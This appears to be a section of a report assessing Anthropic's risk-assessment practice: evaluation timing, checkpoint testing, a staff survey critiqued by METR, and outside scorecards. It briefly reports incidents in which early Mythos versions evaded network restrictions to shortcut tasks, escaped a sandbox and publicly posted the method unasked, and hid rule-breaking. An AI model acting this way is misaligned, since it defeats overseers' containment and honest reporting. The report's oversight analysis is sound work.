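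The page is less reassuring about internal use. In a passage about child safety, Anthropic describes a typical release as employee testing, then early access for selected customers, then general availability. If internal use counts as deployment, some of the testing happens after deployment has begun.

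## What Anthropic's assessments and outside reviews show

Anthropic has published good evidence that it tests its models during training and before release. It did not conduct a separate review before employees widely used a model until February 2026, and that review missed the most worrying behaviour. METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments and has agreed that the risks were low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in one important case.

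### The evaluation that finished three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It disclosed this in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which introduced the version of the policy that the Midas Project later graded. Anthropic said its teams used the extra days to improve the tests and that the delay posed minimal risk.

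Three days hardly matter, but Anthropic's fuller log of the year includes two more serious shortfalls. Some evaluations hadn't used basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it would be when used by a determined person. In one domain, Anthropic also hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin in its 2023 policy, and had relied on rough predictions instead.

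Anthropic thought these shortfalls also posed little risk, partly because its models were still well below the thresholds. But it had used the tests in question to measure how far below they were, which makes this reason less reassuring.

The log is still useful evidence of practice, because Anthropic could report a three-day delay only if it was running tests on a schedule. It is also a self-report, and outsiders would have struggled to discover what it disclosed. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility.

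### Tests during training

Anthropic's system cards show that it tests models before they are finished. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on several snapshots, or checkpoints, of each model from different points in training, including some with safety training and some "helpful-only" versions without it. Anthropic generally ran every test on each snapshot and on the final release candidates, a process it had introduced with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

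Some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking, so Anthropic put the scores from all of them into one report for the people deciding on safeguards. A separate internal team criticised the findings. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. This is some evidence that Anthropic's testers don't resolve every doubt in the company's favour.

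Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic used an older model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the reinforcement-learning phase, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Researchers reviewed the summaries at many points during training. They found that the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and had succeeded in about 0.01 percent, using the internet to download data that would let it take a shortcut on its task.

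This counts as risk assessment during training, but the two cards don't show how early it starts. Anthropic gives no dates for the snapshots and doesn't say how much training each had received. The helpful-only and safety-trained versions had all been through some fine-tuning, so they may all date from the last phase of training, after the long first phase in which a model learns from its main body of data. If so, a model could become dangerous in that first phase and Anthropic wouldn't know until later. Anthropic could have fine-tuned early checkpoints for testing, as it planned to do in 2023, but its account of the process doesn't mention this.

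There is even less evidence about the period before training. Anthropic's explanations of its release decisions don't mention a forecast for either model from before training began, though it may have made one and kept it private. Readers also can't tell whether a worrying result has ever led Anthropic to change or stop a training run. Anthropic writes in the Mythos card that its risk assessments inform decisions about whether to continue training, but it gives no example.

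### Before employees use a model

Until 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model snapshot as soon as it looked ready in tests run during training. With Mythos Preview, those tests pointed to such a large jump in ability that Anthropic added a step. For 24 hours, only a small group could test the first usable version, and Anthropic kept it out of tools that would let it act on the company's own systems.

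That group ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, looked for signs that the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and internal use began on 24 February.

Anthropic later saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In a few other cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to cover it up.

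Anthropic admits it didn't know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard for Anthropic to imitate in automated tests. The short deadline also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the exercise worthwhile and promised to repeat it, with practice runs on earlier snapshots.

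This matters for commitment I if internal use counts as deployment. Anthropic's staff do much more with new models than test them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during "prerelease testing".

### Before and after release

The evidence is strongest for testing before release. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and Anthropic took their results into account. This satisfies the part of commitment I about external evaluations.

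However, some of the tests were on earlier snapshots. Anthropic ran its slower biology trials on one, and argued from automated test scores that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. An outside group also tested an early snapshot of Opus 4. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model and relied on similar scenarios of its own. OpenAI made much the same argument about o1, and Anthropic's version is open to the same objection.

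Anthropic is also running out of informative tests. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the objective ones, so the company relied more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it described as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It also found mistakes late in the assessment that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

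The timing of the Mythos assessment is also open to dispute. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, points out that some partner companies had the model for weeks before Anthropic published its risk analysis on 7 April. The RSP made the analysis due on public deployment but didn't define “public deployment”. The post argues that Anthropic probably broke its policy, though in a way that mattered little for the risk of human extinction.

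Commitment I depends more on whether Anthropic had assessed the model before sharing it than on the date of publication. Anthropic had tested the early versions extensively, but it acknowledges giving some of them to outside pilot users. All the most severe incidents involved early versions, though the pilot users themselves reported no serious incidents.

Anthropic has reassessed its models after release and corrected its own reporting. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it disclosed that chats with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company searched those chats for harmful content. One of its models flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning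 misuse. Anthropic corrected its February report and acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests. The change shows that Anthropic reassessed this risk after its earlier assessment.

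### The survey of 16 employees

The most detailed outside criticism concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

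METR (2026) concluded in May that this evidence was inadequate. One problem was that the most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1 percent chance and one who saw a 45 percent chance would have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 had ticked it, their answers couldn't have established that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises how Anthropic conducted the survey. Anthropic began the survey by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, which METR thought might nudge them towards answers that ruled it out. Anthropic also labelled one table as capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a less reassuring answer, and when Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, four chose the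 reassuring option. The fifth never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic replied that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It said the fifth "was clearly answering something different". METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

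METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. The work would not be fully automated, but progress could speed up enormously and bring the same dangers.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons. It had tested the model itself, and Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had assessed this risk before deployment, as it had promised, but METR's second reason depended on evidence that was available only after release. METR (2026) had similarly said in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 that it would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use.

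### Standing access for outside evaluators

Anthropic has gradually given METR more access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, but METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith. Anthropic could veto publication of the review of the staff survey, but it didn't do so or remove anything from the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR had more editorial independence and more direct access to private information than in earlier work.

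In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its "training pipelines and processes" as well as its finished models. This is the most promising development for testing early in training, the weakest part of Anthropic's record, because evaluators inside the company could see what it tests at that stage.

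A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had six members, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Some critics doubt that this is real oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but the standard doesn't address social ties or the evaluator's authority.

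METR's first results after this announcement, published on 5 November, were mixed for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

Readers can't fully check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to trust METR about much of the evidence behind them.

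### Why other scorecards are harsher

Other reviewers have given Anthropic lower marks than the Seoul Tracker did, mostly because they assess how good its risk management is rather than whether it kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria drawn from established practice in safety-critical industries. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with only 35 percent, and the lowest score was 8 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or had a systematic way of looking for unknown dangers, but Commitment I does not require either.

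SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose researchers worked on that study, had earlier rated the companies out of five. It lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because, it said, the October 2024 policy replaced specific thresholds with vaguer ones. That same policy earned the best grade on the Seoul Tracker. Both assessments can be right, because a vaguer policy can still contain every element the companies promised in Seoul.

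The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has a panel of independent experts grade companies in several areas. Its index is closer to a measure of practice, because the panel considers the tests companies run as well as their policies. For risk assessment, the panel gave Anthropic a B in winter 2025 and a C+ in summer 2026. The lower grade doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic's testing got worse, since experts may reasonably expect more thorough assessments as models become more dangerous.

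Anthropic assessed the risk of automated research before releasing Opus 4.6, so it would probably pass a check of whether it kept commitment I. But the standards of aviation or nuclear power would require it to show how likely a catastrophe was and how it knew. By those standards, a staff survey in which 15 employees put the chance at below 50 percent would be a very poor answer.
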